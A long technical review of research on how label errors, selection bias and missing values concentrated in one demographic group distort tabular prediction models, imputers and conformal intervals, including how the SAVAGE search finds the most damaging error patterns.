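Averages over 15 datasets hide large differences between them. With ResNet, biased noise in the Voting and Sepsis datasets reduced AUC and widened group gaps. In Income and Public Coverage, where the errors affected racial groups, the gaps widened considerably while AUC barely changed. In Hospital Mortality, AUC dropped sharply and the gaps stayed fairly stable. One possible explanation is that deaths are so rare in that dataset that the model predicts few of them in any age group. Its true positive rates would then be similarly low for all groups, even as its ranking of patients got worse.

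In experiments on the Unemployment dataset, gaps between groups grew without any visible loss of accuracy. About 3.5% of the people in the dataset are unemployed. The biased noise mostly relabelled employed people as unemployed in one racial group, which makes up 23% of the rows. Accuracy stayed near 97% for the models tested, but logistic regression's equal opportunity gap reached 0.79. With correct labels, its group gaps were about 0.16.

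Suppose 30% of the "employed" labels in one group are wrongly changed to "unemployed". If a group member's true probability of being unemployed is η, the recorded share of unemployed people among similar members is η + 0.3(1 − η), which exceeds one half once η is above about 29%. A model that fits these labels predicts "unemployed" for group members above that level, but for everyone else the cut-off is still 50%. Few people fall between the two cut-offs, so overall accuracy hardly changes. But unemployed people are more likely than others to be in that range, so the true positive rate can rise a lot in one group and stay the same in the other.

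The clean results on this dataset also need careful interpretation, because a model that predicted "employed" for everyone would have an equal opportunity gap of zero and an accuracy of about 97%. Two transformer models started with gaps of about zero, which Jackson and colleagues describe as near-perfect fairness.

### When two conditions define the group

Label errors that occur only in rows meeting two conditions affect few rows, and they had little effect on overall performance. They could still do great harm within that small group. In College Scorecard, 6.49% of rows met both conditions. As the flip rate in those rows rose from 10% to 40%, the equalized odds gap for veteran status more than tripled, though even at 40% fewer than 3% of all labels were wrong.

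In the Unemployment data, Jackson and colleagues combined race with migration status, which narrowed the group to 4.39% of the rows. CatBoost's accuracy changed by 0.12%, while some gaps for minority groups grew by up to 700%. Such percentages exaggerate the change when the initial gap is small, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.08 is a 700% increase.

Errors that require only one of two conditions can affect many more rows than errors that require both. In the Income dataset, they could affect 69% of the rows, and accuracy fell by about 4% across models. In Hospital Readmission, errors that required both conditions mainly widened the gap between racial groups, while errors that required only one did more to widen the gap between men and women.

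A group can have the worst predictions without having the most wrong labels. When Jackson and colleagues made label errors in the Hospital Readmission data more common with age, patients aged 30 to 40 had a larger equalized odds gap than older patients, despite having fewer wrong labels. The researchers attribute this to false positives among the younger patients, caused by too many "yes" labels among the older ones. An audit that checked only the age group with the most label errors would have missed this gap.

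### Which models resist concentrated errors

Boosting models did best on clean data and under random errors, but transformers often did better when the errors were in one group. Jackson and colleagues compared FT Transformer with XGBoost, the most robust of their boosting models. With errors in one group, FT Transformer reached a higher best AUC on 10 of 13 datasets and lost a third less AUC on average.

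That advantage depends on tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate. The standard deviation of FT Transformer's accuracy across settings was 6.2%, compared with 2.03% for XGBoost, and its average accuracy over all settings fell more than XGBoost's. A developer picks settings by testing them on labelled data. If those labels contain the same errors as the training data, the developer may not find the settings that produced the best results in the benchmark.

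Jackson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that attention reduces the weight of corrupted inputs, while boosting, which picks the split of the data that looks best at each step, relies too heavily on corrupted features. MixUp, a training method that blends pairs of rows, lost little accuracy under biased noise, but it was only 77% accurate on clean data, so the small loss can be misleading. Models with built-in fairness constraints were also vulnerable, even when the researchers specified which feature the errors depended on.

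### Patterns chosen to do the most harm

In Fault Lines, the researchers chose in advance which group would receive the errors. Zhu and colleagues instead used their system, SAVAGE, to search for the most harmful error pattern within a set limit on how much data could be corrupted. They tested label errors and selection bias on Adult and on Employee, a table of 4,700 personnel records used to predict who will resign. Before training a logistic regression, they ran the corrupted data through four automated data-preparation tools: BoostClean, DiffPrep, H2O and AutoSklearn.

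On Adult, an error budget of 15% pushed AUC below 0.6 with every tool. Missing values did less damage even at a 30% budget. On Employee, a 25% budget pushed AUC below 0.45 with every tool, whether SAVAGE flipped labels or removed rows. Missing values did comparable harm only when they affected about 50% of rows. According to Zhu and colleagues, the difference arises because label errors and selection bias distort the relationship between features and labels more directly than missing values do.

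At an AUC of 0.45, there is a 55% chance that a random employee who resigned has a lower score than a random employee who stayed, so reversing every score would improve the ranking. Random label flips at rates below one half don't normally push the AUC below 0.5, so a value well below that is a sign that the model has learned a false pattern.

Selection bias can have this effect even if every remaining record is correct. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees in each of two offices, and 400 resign in the northern office and 200 in the southern one. A model that uses only the office ranks northern employees as more likely to resign, with an AUC of 0.62. If the company loses the records of 300 northerners who resigned, which is 15% of all its records, the northern resignation rate appears to be 100 out of 700, or 14%, compared with 20% in the south. A model trained on the remaining records ranks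 the southern employees as more likely to resign, and its AUC on the full workforce is 0.38. If no records were lost, mislabeling 201 of the northerners who resigned as having stayed would be enough to reverse the ranking.

At a budget of 5%, DiffPrep, which adapts its cleaning steps to the model, had the highest AUC in three of the four combinations of dataset and error type. AutoSklearn performed well under selection bias but badly otherwise. H2O, which does little beyond filling missing values with averages and rescaling the columns, was never the best but was relatively stable.

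Of the four tools, only BoostClean is meant to handle label errors, so the label-error results provide little evidence of how well specialised cleaning would work. The results are also worst cases, because SAVAGE measures the effect of each candidate pattern on the test data and keeps the most damaging ones. Ordinary clerical mistakes are not selected for the damage they do.

### Missing people and mislabelled people

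A common explanation for poor predictions about a group is that the training data contain too few of its members. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used seven datasets to compare this problem with wrong labels. They removed a random share of the disadvantaged group from the training data to create underrepresentation, and changed a share of the group's "yes" labels to "no" to create label bias. They kept the test data free of both.

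The table gives equal opportunity gaps for some of the comparisons. COMPAS contains records of American criminal defendants, and "yes" means the person did not reoffend. Folktables is a newer census dataset, used here to predict employment.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | 20% of group's "yes" labels flipped | All of group's "yes" labels flipped | Whole group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
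| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Folktables, people who aren't white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

On Adult, flipping a fifth of the "yes" labels among women widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. Few women in Adult earn over $50,000, so those flips changed only about 0.7% of all labels. The true positive rate for women fell from 0.53 to 0.40, while the rate for men stayed at 0.61. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell only from 0.77 to 0.76.

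Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers focus too much on underrepresentation in training data. They even suggest that leaving a group out can be better than including it with biased labels, but the evidence for this is weak. With 20% of the "yes" labels flipped, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of the reductions were smaller than the variation between runs.

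Ceccon and colleagues found that missing people do little harm, whereas removing rows was very damaging in the SAVAGE experiments. The results differ because the rows were chosen differently. Ceccon and colleagues removed group members regardless of their labels, so the remaining members still represented the group accurately. SAVAGE can choose rows by both group and label, as in the example of the two offices, so the rows that remain misrepresent the group.

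The COMPAS row shows that a model can fail badly even when the gap between groups is small. Flipping all the "yes" labels of Black defendants to "no" cut logistic regression's true positive rate from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants. The gap hardly changed because the rate fell by a similar amount for both groups. A support vector machine did even worse: it predicted "no" for almost everyone, which reduced the gap to zero.

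### Whether the model can recognise the group

In each comparison, Ceccon and colleagues excluded the attribute that defined the groups, such as sex in Adult, from the features. Their models could therefore treat groups differently only by using proxies, which are other features that reveal group membership. To measure the proxies' strength, they trained a classifier to predict group membership from the remaining features. Its AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.998 for sex in the X-rays, but only 0.69 for race in COMPAS and 0.68 in Folktables.

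Strong proxies confined the damage to the mislabelled group and produced the widest gaps, while weak proxies let the damage spread to other people. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from the Adult dataset one at a time, label bias widened the gap less and less. This is better evidence than a comparison between datasets, although the removed columns may also have contained information about income.

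Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, found a similar pattern in medical images. They relabelled 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy in 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. Accuracy fell significantly only where a classifier could identify the group with an AUC above 0.9, and the drop for the mislabelled group grew as identification got easier. However, all the combinations above 0.9 used chest X-rays, and all those below used photographs of skin or the retina. The type of image or the amount of data could explain part of the difference.

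Stanley and colleagues avoided this problem by using one collection of about 192,000 mammograms. The task was to tell dense breast tissue from less dense tissue. In each experiment, they chose one group and relabelled 30% of its patients in the second-densest category as "not dense", so the direction of the errors and the rate within the group were always the same. Some groups consisted of images from one manufacturer's machines, and a neural network could identify these groups perfectly. For comparison, they divided the images at random into three groups that no model could tell apart.

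When the label errors were in Fujifilm images, which make up 2.7% of the collection, the true positive rate for those images dropped from 0.923 to 0.750. The rate for other manufacturers' images fell by less than 1%. When the errors were in one of the random groups, that group's rate dropped only from 0.916 to 0.910, although the group was much larger and so had about 13 times as many wrong labels as the Fujifilm group, roughly 4.5% of the whole collection compared with 0.35%.

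This is the clearest evidence that concentration itself causes harm, because when a network cannot recognise the group, one-way errors in that group are in effect spread over everyone. The experiment covered only one task, one error rate and groups defined by equipment. The X-ray results show that a neural network can identify some demographic groups almost as easily, but nobody has repeated the experiment with demographic groups on the same collection.

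Stanley and colleagues also found that wrong labels can cause most of their harm after training, when a developer chooses the cut-off for a "yes" prediction. The researchers set the cut-off so that the model would classify 10% of the "not dense" images in a separate validation set as dense. If the validation set contains the same errors as the training data, some dense images are labelled "not dense", and the model's correct predictions about them count as false positives. The developer then raises the cut-off to get back to 10%, and the model misses more dense tissue.

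The effect was largest for Hologic, whose machines produced 89% of the images. With errors in the Hologic training labels but a correct validation set, the true positive rate for Hologic images was 0.898, close to the original 0.915. With the same errors in the validation set, it was 0.518. Training errors in the random group had been almost harmless, but a biased validation set lowered that group's true positive rate to 0.826. The true positive rates of the two groups with correct labels fell by about as much.

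## How missing values in one group mislead a model

A wrong label goes straight into training, but software called an imputer usually fills in a missing value first. The model then treats the filled value like any other. The harm depends on which rows were missing values and what the imputer filled in.

### From an empty cell to a wrong prediction

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers, and one column is 1 for the 55 who owned a home and 0 for the 45 who rented. The imputer fills missing values with the column's median, which here is the more common value.

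Suppose a dataset has 55 owners, coded 1, and 45 renters, coded 0, and an imputer fills missing values with the median. If 11 values go missing at random, about six belong to owners and five to renters. The median of the other 89 values is still 1, so the imputer fills every gap with 1 and gets about six right. The median would change only if all 11 missing values belonged to owners, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,200. But if something systematic removes the values of 11 owners, 44 owners and 45 renters remain, so the median becomes 0 and the imputer gets all 11 gaps wrong.

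Whether this misleads the model depends on the labels of those 11 people. Suppose 30 of the owners and 18 of the renters repaid their loans. The table shows the repayment rates in the data after imputation.

| Whose value is missing | What the imputer writes | Repaid, among recorded owners | Repaid, among recorded renters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | – | 30 of 55 (55%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| 11 random borrowers | Owner | 32 of 60 (53%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
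| 11 owners, whether or not they repaid | Renter | 24 of 44 (55%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| 11 owners who repaid | Renter | 19 of 44 (43%) | 29 of 56 (52%) |

The imputer records all 11 owners with missing values as renters. If the 11 are a fair sample of owners, the model still learns roughly the right thing. If they all repaid, moving their records to the renter group makes renters look more likely to repay than owners. A model that predicts the more common outcome for each group is then right about 43 of the 100 borrowers instead of 57, and its AUC falls from 0.57 to 0.43.

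Existing gaps in the data can make the damage much larger. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers and has lost 300 of the home-ownership values at random, leaving 355 owners and 345 renters. The imputer fills all 300 gaps with "owner". If 11 more owners lose their values, 344 owners and 345 renters remain, and the imputer fills all 311 gaps with "renter". Pipelines normally use the training median for new applicants too, so if 30% of applicants leave the question blank, those 11 lost values could change the predictions for all of them. The limit of two lost predictions per flipped label doesn't apply here.

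### Four ways to fill a gap

Mean imputation fills missing values with the column's average. In the example with 100 borrowers, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.49 when 11 owners lose their values, so the filled-in value changes slightly instead of switching from 1 to 0 as the median does. Zhu and colleagues found that median imputation did worse than mean imputation in all their experiments, and they give this difference as the reason. The result is a little surprising because analysts often prefer the median for its resistance to extreme values, but a yes-or-no column has none.

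Filling in the mean doesn't solve the problem, though. If the 11 owners with missing values all repaid, their filled values equal the column's average and don't affect the slope of a least-squares line. The line reflects only the remaining rows, where 43% of owners and 40% of renters repaid, so the estimated difference is three points instead of the true 15. Deleting the 11 incomplete rows introduces selection bias and gives the same slope.

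Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the complete rows most similar in the other columns and averages their values. Iterative imputation fits a regression that predicts the incomplete column from the others, fills the gaps with its predictions, and repeats this for each incomplete column until the values stabilise. Both can recover a lost value if the other columns contain enough information about it. For instance, if owners tend to be older and earn more, an older borrower with a high income will probably get the right value.

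Both methods, however, learn only from complete rows, which is a weakness when the gaps are concentrated in one group. If housing status is missing for every owner under 30, the only complete rows for people under 30 belong to renters. The nearest neighbours of a young owner are then mostly young renters, so the imputer fills in "renter". Random gaps would have left some complete rows for young owners to learn from.

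Zhu and colleagues compared the four methods on Adult with an error budget of 50%, using SAVAGE to search for the worst pattern of missing values for each one. Logistic regression then had an AUC of 0.67 with nearest-neighbour imputation, 0.53 with iterative imputation, 0.39 with the mean and 0.36 with the median. The automated tools did worse than nearest-neighbour and iterative imputation, with AUCs between 0.32 for H2O and 0.46 for BoostClean.

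Some analysts also add an indicator, which *A Comparison of Modeling Preprocessing Techniques* (2023) describes as a yes-or-no column that records whether the value was missing. In the bank's data, a model with this column would learn to associate a missing value with repayment, since all 11 people with missing values repaid. That helps if future gaps arise in the same way. If the bank fixes its records and future applications are complete, the indicator will always be "no" and the model will be left with the three-point difference.

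### Why gaps that depend on the label are hardest to undo

An imputer in a prediction pipeline normally uses only the features, because a new applicant has no label yet. Two borrowers with the same features therefore get the same imputed value, even if one repaid and the other defaulted. When values are missing mainly for people who repaid, the imputation errors correlate with the label, and the model learns this correlation as if it were a real pattern.

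Zhu and colleagues have good evidence that missing values do the most harm when the gaps depend on both the label and the missing value itself. On the Employee dataset, with H2O filling the gaps, they tested all 5,619 sets of columns that could determine which cells in a column go missing, and tuned each set to do as much harm as possible. Of these, 4,885 lowered AUC by less than 0.08, and only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more. In all 16, the gaps depended on both the label and the missing value, although only 31% of the 5,619 sets passed the rules that required this.

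One response is to let the imputer use the label during training. Statisticians who estimate treatment effects often do this by including the outcome when they impute missing values. *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference* (2026) tests this in simulations where some people's exposure status is missing. Imputing the exposure without the outcome made the estimated effect about 46% too small when the gaps depended only on other recorded features, and 68% too small when they also depended on the outcome. Including the outcome removed nearly all of this bias.

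Simulations in *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (2023) suggest that replacing each missing value with a single best estimate, predicted using the outcome, makes the relation between feature and outcome too steep. Drawing each replacement at random from a range of plausible values avoids this.

Using the label to fill the gaps would only partly help the bank. The causal simulations assume that recorded information explains the gaps, but the bank's gaps also depend on home ownership, which is the missing value itself. Among the people who repaid, the records show 19 owners and 18 renters, but the true numbers are 30 and 18. An imputer that filled the gaps in the recorded proportions would restore only five or six of the 11 missing owners. *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026), which tries to recover the model that complete data would have produced, also assumes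 in its analysis that the probabilities of missingness are known and don't depend on the missing values. Zhu and colleagues don't report testing an imputer that uses the label, so it's unclear how much of the damage in their experiments it would have prevented.

### Missing values on four datasets

Zhu and colleagues used SAVAGE to remove values from one column at a time in the Adult, Employee, Credit Card and SQF datasets. Credit Card has 30,000 customers, and the task is to predict who will default. SQF has 48,000 records of police stops, and the task is to predict whether the officer frisked the person. They removed values from the training data and left the test data complete.

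With logistic regression, missing values in fewer than 10% of rows were enough to lower AUC by more than 0.05 for most cleaning methods, with the exception of DiffPrep on Credit Card. With missing values in 30% of rows, AUC fell by more than 0.15 in most cases, except for DiffPrep and nearest-neighbour imputation on Credit Card and the methods tested on SQF. Zhu and colleagues attribute the SQF result to the dataset's lack of highly predictive features, since removing values from a column does little harm if the model didn't rely much on it.

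These losses may be slightly overstated for some methods. Zhu and colleagues measured each loss against the best AUC that any method reached on uncorrupted data, so a method that scored lower on that data would show a loss even with no missing values.

A bigger complication is that the Adult results may be based on only three of the dataset's 14 features. Both the published paper and its longer version list three columns for Adult. This could be a misprint, but logistic regression's F1 of 0.555 on the uncorrupted data is low for Adult, which is consistent with a very small set of features. With only three columns, each holds a large share of the information, and the other two can't make up for its loss. Nearest-neighbour and iterative imputation also have only those two to work from. A model with all 14 features, several of which overlap (education and occupation, for example), would probably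 be harmed less by damage to one column.

The small number of columns can't be the whole explanation, since Employee has only nine columns and Credit Card eight, and most methods lost similar amounts of AUC there. Having so few columns is still a good reason not to apply the Adult figures to a bank or hospital that uses dozens of features.

The choice of cleaning method mattered more for some models than for others. With a 30% budget on Adult, the gap in AUC between the best and worst methods was 0.3 for a small neural network, 0.2 for a decision tree and 0.1 for a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Random forests also had consistently higher AUCs than the other two models, most clearly on Employee, which suggests that their gap was not narrow because every method did badly. Zhu and colleagues think that averaging over many trees makes the model less likely to fit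 accidental patterns in the filled values. The same cleaning methods tended to work best for decision trees and random forests, so a developer who switches between them may not need to choose a new imputer.

### Hand-made patterns and worst-case patterns

Other researchers have found imputation much more reliable. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 ways of handling missing values on seven datasets with six types of model, a total of 29,736 pipelines. Their benchmark, Shades-of-Null, puts missing values in both the training and the test data. In some scenarios the values are missing for the same reason in both, and in others the reason changes between training and testing. One scenario mixes all three kinds of missingness.

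The researchers wrote the rules for removing values by hand, to resemble situations that could occur in practice. In a diabetes dataset, for example, one rule removes family history and medication use for 20% of women and 10% of men. Another removes family history for 25% of people who have relatives with diabetes and 5% of those who don't. None of the rules for this dataset uses the label.

No method of handling missing values was best in every case. Three of the more elaborate methods generally gave the highest F1 scores, including MissForest, which predicts missing values with random forests. Filling gaps with the median or the most common value was sometimes just as good. Deleting incomplete rows was the worst strategy, and lowered F1 on the diabetes data by as much as 0.1 when values were missing not at random. Methods designed for such data did no better than the other leading methods.

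Imputation accuracy was a poor guide to prediction accuracy. On the diabetes data, some methods restored the missing categories almost perfectly and one got almost none right, yet the resulting models all had F1 scores close to 1. Arif Khan and colleagues think strong models can compensate for poorly imputed values. *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (2026) also cites earlier research in which better imputation improved classification only marginally. An audit that checks only how close imputed values are to the true ones could therefore reject a harmless imputer or approve a harmful one.

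Differences between groups were less predictable. When values were missing in the same way in training and testing, the difference in true positive rates mostly stayed close to that of a model trained on complete data. When the cause or amount of missingness changed, the difference could grow or shrink, with no consistent trend across methods. The fairest imputer before deployment may therefore not be the fairest afterwards.

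F1, however, fell only slightly with most methods for handling missing values, even when half the training rows had them. On the diabetes data, it fell by about 5%, compared with 10% for deletion.

Zhu and colleagues used the same dataset, which they call India Diabetes, to check whether such results are too optimistic. They used SAVAGE to select which values to remove from the training data, and they removed values at random from the test data. With complete data, F1 was 0.95. With a 10% budget, F1 was 0.81 for SAVAGE's pattern and 0.88 for the Shades-of-Null pattern. With a 30% budget, F1 fell to 0.36 for SAVAGE's pattern but was 0.87 for the Shades-of-Null pattern. They also tried all five Shades-of-Null patterns, and none brought F1 below 0.86.

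SAVAGE's pattern at the 10% budget removed values for people who had type 2 diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies, but kept them for people with the same history who did not have diabetes. Few or no people with that history in the remaining complete records have diabetes, so a model can learn to associate the history with not having the disease unless the imputer restores the lost values.

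Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the label, because their search, SAVAGE, could use it and the Shades-of-Null patterns don't. The Employee results support this explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. SAVAGE also selected its pattern by measuring F1 on the test data, and it put all the missing values in one column, while Shades-of-Null spread them over four. Running the search again without access to the label would show how much each difference contributed.

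Some of these gaps are also more likely than others. A clinic could easily use a different form for patients it has already diagnosed, and lose one answer for all of them. An ordinary mistake that affects only diagnosed patients with few pregnancies and no family history is harder to imagine. The F1 of 0.36 is best read as a warning about what label-dependent gaps can do, and the benchmark's 0.87 as a result for milder gaps that don't depend on the label.

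The two research teams also differ on when values go missing. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter* (2026) notes that in some applications values are missing only from the training data, as in most of the SAVAGE experiments. This can happen when a hospital trains a model on old paper records and then uses it with a complete electronic form. *Jenga*, an earlier framework for testing models on faulty data, covers the reverse case, where the training data is clean and the test data has errors, so a pipeline that passes one of these tests could still fail the other.

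### Prediction intervals that miss too often

Missing values can also make a model's uncertainty estimates wrong. Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, the developer keeps some rows out of training as a calibration set and measures the model's errors on them. If 95% of the errors are below 40 points and the model predicts a severity of 150 for a new patient, the 95% interval is about 110 to 190.

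This works with any model, however poor, as long as the calibration rows and the new rows are exchangeable. In practice, this means the same process produces both, so nothing distinguishes a new row from a calibration row.

Zhu and colleagues used split conformal prediction to predict disease severity in a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, unrelated to India Diabetes. They also tested CP-MDA-Nested, a version designed for missing values. It hides extra values so that the calibration rows and new rows it compares have the same gaps. SAVAGE removed about 20% to 24% of the values in one column of the training data. The table shows coverage, the share of test patients whose true severity was inside the predicted interval.

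| Target coverage | Method | Complete training data | Training data with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Split conformal | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| 95% | CP-MDA-Nested | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| 80% | Split conformal | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| 80% | CP-MDA-Nested | 81.6% | 73.5% |

When coverage fell from 96.2% to 91.7%, the share of patients outside their interval more than doubled, from 3.8% to 8.3%. The exact figures are uncertain because the dataset is small and coverage varied by two to five points between runs. However, all four results fell, and each ended below its target.

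Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to SAVAGE's gaps breaking an assumption behind CP-MDA-Nested: among people with the same features, whether a value is missing must not depend on the label. But this can't explain why the simpler method also failed, because that method doesn't need the assumption. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, proved that split conformal prediction keeps its average coverage after imputation whatever causes the gaps, provided that the calibration rows and new rows are exchangeable. They weren't exchangeable in this experiment, because the training data had gaps and the test data had none. The simpler method probably failed because the model had fitted the distorted data, so its errors were smaller on equally distorted calibration rows than on complete rows.

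Even when the calibration and new rows are exchangeable, the guarantee applies only to average coverage across everyone. In simulations by Zaffran and colleagues, ordinary intervals contained the true value far too rarely for people whose most informative feature was missing. If older patients are missing a key test result more often than others, their intervals will probably fail to contain the true value more often, even though overall coverage still meets its target.

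CP-MDA was meant to fix this, but its proof requires values to be missing completely at random. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees the target coverage for each combination of missing features, whatever the reason they are missing. The guarantee holds only if values go missing in the same way in the calibration rows and the new rows. If a hospital corrected a faulty form after collecting its training data, the guarantee would no longer apply, and the hospital would have to recalibrate the model on records from the new form.

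## How a search finds the most harmful error pattern

Even a small table allows thousands of error patterns, and a researcher choosing them by hand can test only a few. Zhu and colleagues designed SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis Via Automatic Generation of Errors) as a stress test that automates the choice. The user supplies clean data, a pipeline, a performance measure such as AUC, a type of error, a maximum amount of error, and any restrictions on which patterns count as plausible. SAVAGE then corrupts the training data with one pattern at a time, reruns the whole pipeline for each, and returns the most harmful pattern it has found.

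The search produces a short rule that specifies the affected rows and the probability of an error in each, such as "erase the income of 80% of renters over 60 who repaid their loans". SAVAGE uses only the pipeline's input data and output score, so it can test software whose inner workings are hidden. Most poisoning methods, by contrast, require information about how a tiny change in each training value would alter the model.

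### Describing an error as a rule

SAVAGE describes an error with a dependency graph and a corruption template. The graph shows which columns influence the error, and the template is a rule with blanks for the details.

In the graph for the loan example from Zhu and colleagues, where rejected minority applicants' repayment outcomes go missing, three arrows lead to the recorded outcome: one from the true outcome, one from the applicant's demographic group and one from a random number. Income may well affect whether people repay, but it gets no arrow unless it also affects which outcomes go missing. The template is:

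recorded outcome = missing, if group = d and outcome = y and N ≤ p; otherwise, the true outcome

N is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each row, and d, y and p are the blanks. The example sets d to "minority", y to "rejected" and p to 0.95, so with 200 rejected minority applicants, about 190 outcomes disappear. (The example is a little loose, because it uses the same variable for repayment and rejection, and a rejected applicant has no loan to repay.)

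The method is the same for label errors and selection bias, except that SAVAGE flips the labels of matching rows to create label errors and deletes the rows to create selection bias. Conditions can also be ranges, such as ages 60 to 75. A row can be corrupted only if it meets all the conditions in a rule.

### What the search minimises

Zhu and colleagues define the most harmful pattern as the allowed pattern M that gives the lowest value of

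E[Ψ(A(M(D_train)), D_test)]

Read from the inside out, the formula starts with M, which corrupts the training data. The pipeline A then turns the corrupted data into a model, and Ψ is that model's score on clean test data. E averages the score over the random draws that decide which matching rows get an error. A pattern is allowed if the expected number of corrupted rows is within the budget and the pattern meets the user's other limits. In the loan example, the expected number is 200 × 0.95 = 190, which SAVAGE can calculate without training a model.

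SAVAGE cannot test every pattern. A table with 14 features and a label has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible sets of columns for the conditions, and each set allows a huge number of ranges and probabilities. SAVAGE therefore runs one search inside another. The outer search chooses the columns, and for each choice the inner search looks for the most harmful ranges and probability.

### Choosing the columns

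The outer search is a beam search, which builds a rule one column at a time. It first tests rules with a single column and keeps the most harmful few, called the beam. It then adds each remaining column in turn to the rules in the beam, tests the longer rules, and again keeps the most harmful. The search stops when longer rules do no more damage than shorter ones or when the rules reach a maximum length.

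Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with four columns (work, age, gender and race) and a beam that holds one rule. The table shows a search of this kind, with invented AUCs.

| Round | Lowest AUC found for each set of columns | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work 0.70; age 0.74; race 0.78; gender 0.80 | Work |
| 2 | Work and gender 0.55; work and age 0.62; work and race 0.66 | Work and gender |
| 3 | Work, gender and age 0.56; work, gender and race 0.57 | Work and gender; the search stops |

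The search tested 9 of the 15 possible sets. It skips a much larger share of the sets in larger tables. With 15 columns, a search with a beam of one tests at most 120 of the 32,767 sets.

The disadvantage is that the search can miss columns that do harm only in combination. Suppose a rule based on age and race would have lowered the AUC to 0.45. The search never tested it, because the work column alone did more damage than age or race alone. A beam that held two rules would have kept age after the first round and tested age with race in the second. Running time grows in proportion to the size of the beam.

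The search can find a less harmful rule after adding a column, as it did in the third round, because the inner search tries only a limited number of settings and can miss the most harmful ones when there are more to choose from. Trying every setting would avoid this, because a rule that includes age could accept every age and would then be the same as the rule without it.

SAVAGE also shortens the search by restricting the rules it considers. Every rule must include the label and, when the errors are missing values, the column where values go missing. SAVAGE also caps the number of columns in each rule to avoid rules that match only a handful of rows.

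### Setting the ranges and the probability

The inner search uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which decides what to try next from the results of past trials. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) credits the method to Bergstra and colleagues in 2011. A Parzen estimator turns a few observed points into a smooth estimate of how common each value is. "Tree-structured" means that some settings exist only when others have certain values. For example, a neural network has a setting for its third layer only if it has three layers. SAVAGE uses TPE to make a model's performance worse, although developers normally use it to improve performance.

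As Lockhart, Peng and colleagues (2021) describe in *Explaining Inference Queries with Bayesian Optimization*, TPE starts by trying random settings and divides the results into a small good group and a larger bad group. For SAVAGE, "good" means a low AUC. TPE then estimates how common each value is in each group, and next tries the value with the highest ratio of good to bad.

Suppose SAVAGE has tried 20 minimum ages for a rule. The four most harmful trials, which form the good group, all used a minimum age between 55 and 65, and so did two of the other 16. Values in that range are 4/4 ÷ 2/16 = 8 times as common in the good group as in the rest, so the next trial will probably use one of them. For a column of categories, TPE counts how often each category appears in the group and adds one to every count so that it can still pick categories it hasn't tried.

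Lockhart and colleagues use the same method to find errors that are already in the data. In their example, a website's network problems lead customers to confirm their purchases several times, and a script wrongly labels them all as repeat buyers. The search looks for a rule, here one website and a range of dates, that picks out records whose removal makes a suspicious result go away. Short rules are a reasonable way to describe accidents like this one, in which one faulty system affected one set of customers for a limited time.

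In the version Lockhart and colleagues describe, TPE makes a separate estimate for each setting. This could be a weakness when the search has a budget, because the budget makes the settings depend on each other. A rule that matches twice as many people can corrupt only half as large a share of them, so the most harmful error probability depends on the range the rule covers. SAVAGE adjusts any setting that breaks the budget, but TPE may still need many trials to find a good combination.

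### Testing the parts of the search

Zhu and colleagues compared beam search with a simpler method that tests 100 random dependency graphs and keeps the most harmful one. Both methods used TPE to set the ranges and probabilities. On Adult with a 50% budget and mean imputation, beam search cut logistic regression's AUC to 0.39, while the random graphs left it at 0.80. Beam search also did more damage with the other seven cleaning methods. Its advantage was smallest with nearest-neighbour imputation, where the AUC was 0.67 for beam search and 0.80 for the random graphs.

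They attribute the difference to the vast number of possible graphs, but this is hard to reconcile with the three columns they list for Adult, which would allow at most 45 graphs. Three features and a label can form 15 sets of columns for the conditions, and values could be missing from any of the three features. A sample of 100 random graphs would miss any particular one only about 11% of the time. Either the experiment used more columns, or the two methods didn't choose from the same graphs. Beam search probably helps in larger tables, but the size of its advantage here is uncertain.

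The results also varied between repeated runs. Over five runs, the standard deviation of beam search's AUC was 0.14 with mean imputation and 0.16 with AutoSklearn, but close to zero with most other methods. Some runs ended with a much less harmful pattern than others, so it is safer to repeat the search and keep the most harmful pattern found.

Zhu and colleagues tested TPE on 20 random dependency graphs, setting the ranges and probabilities with either TPE or random guessing. TPE consistently found more harmful settings than random guessing did for all four types of model, and its advantage was clearest for the most harmful graphs.

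Zhu and colleagues also checked the shortcuts against their test of all 5,619 graphs on the Employee dataset. Requiring every rule to include the label and the incomplete column left 1,769 graphs, including the 16 most harmful, and cut the running time by 68.5%.

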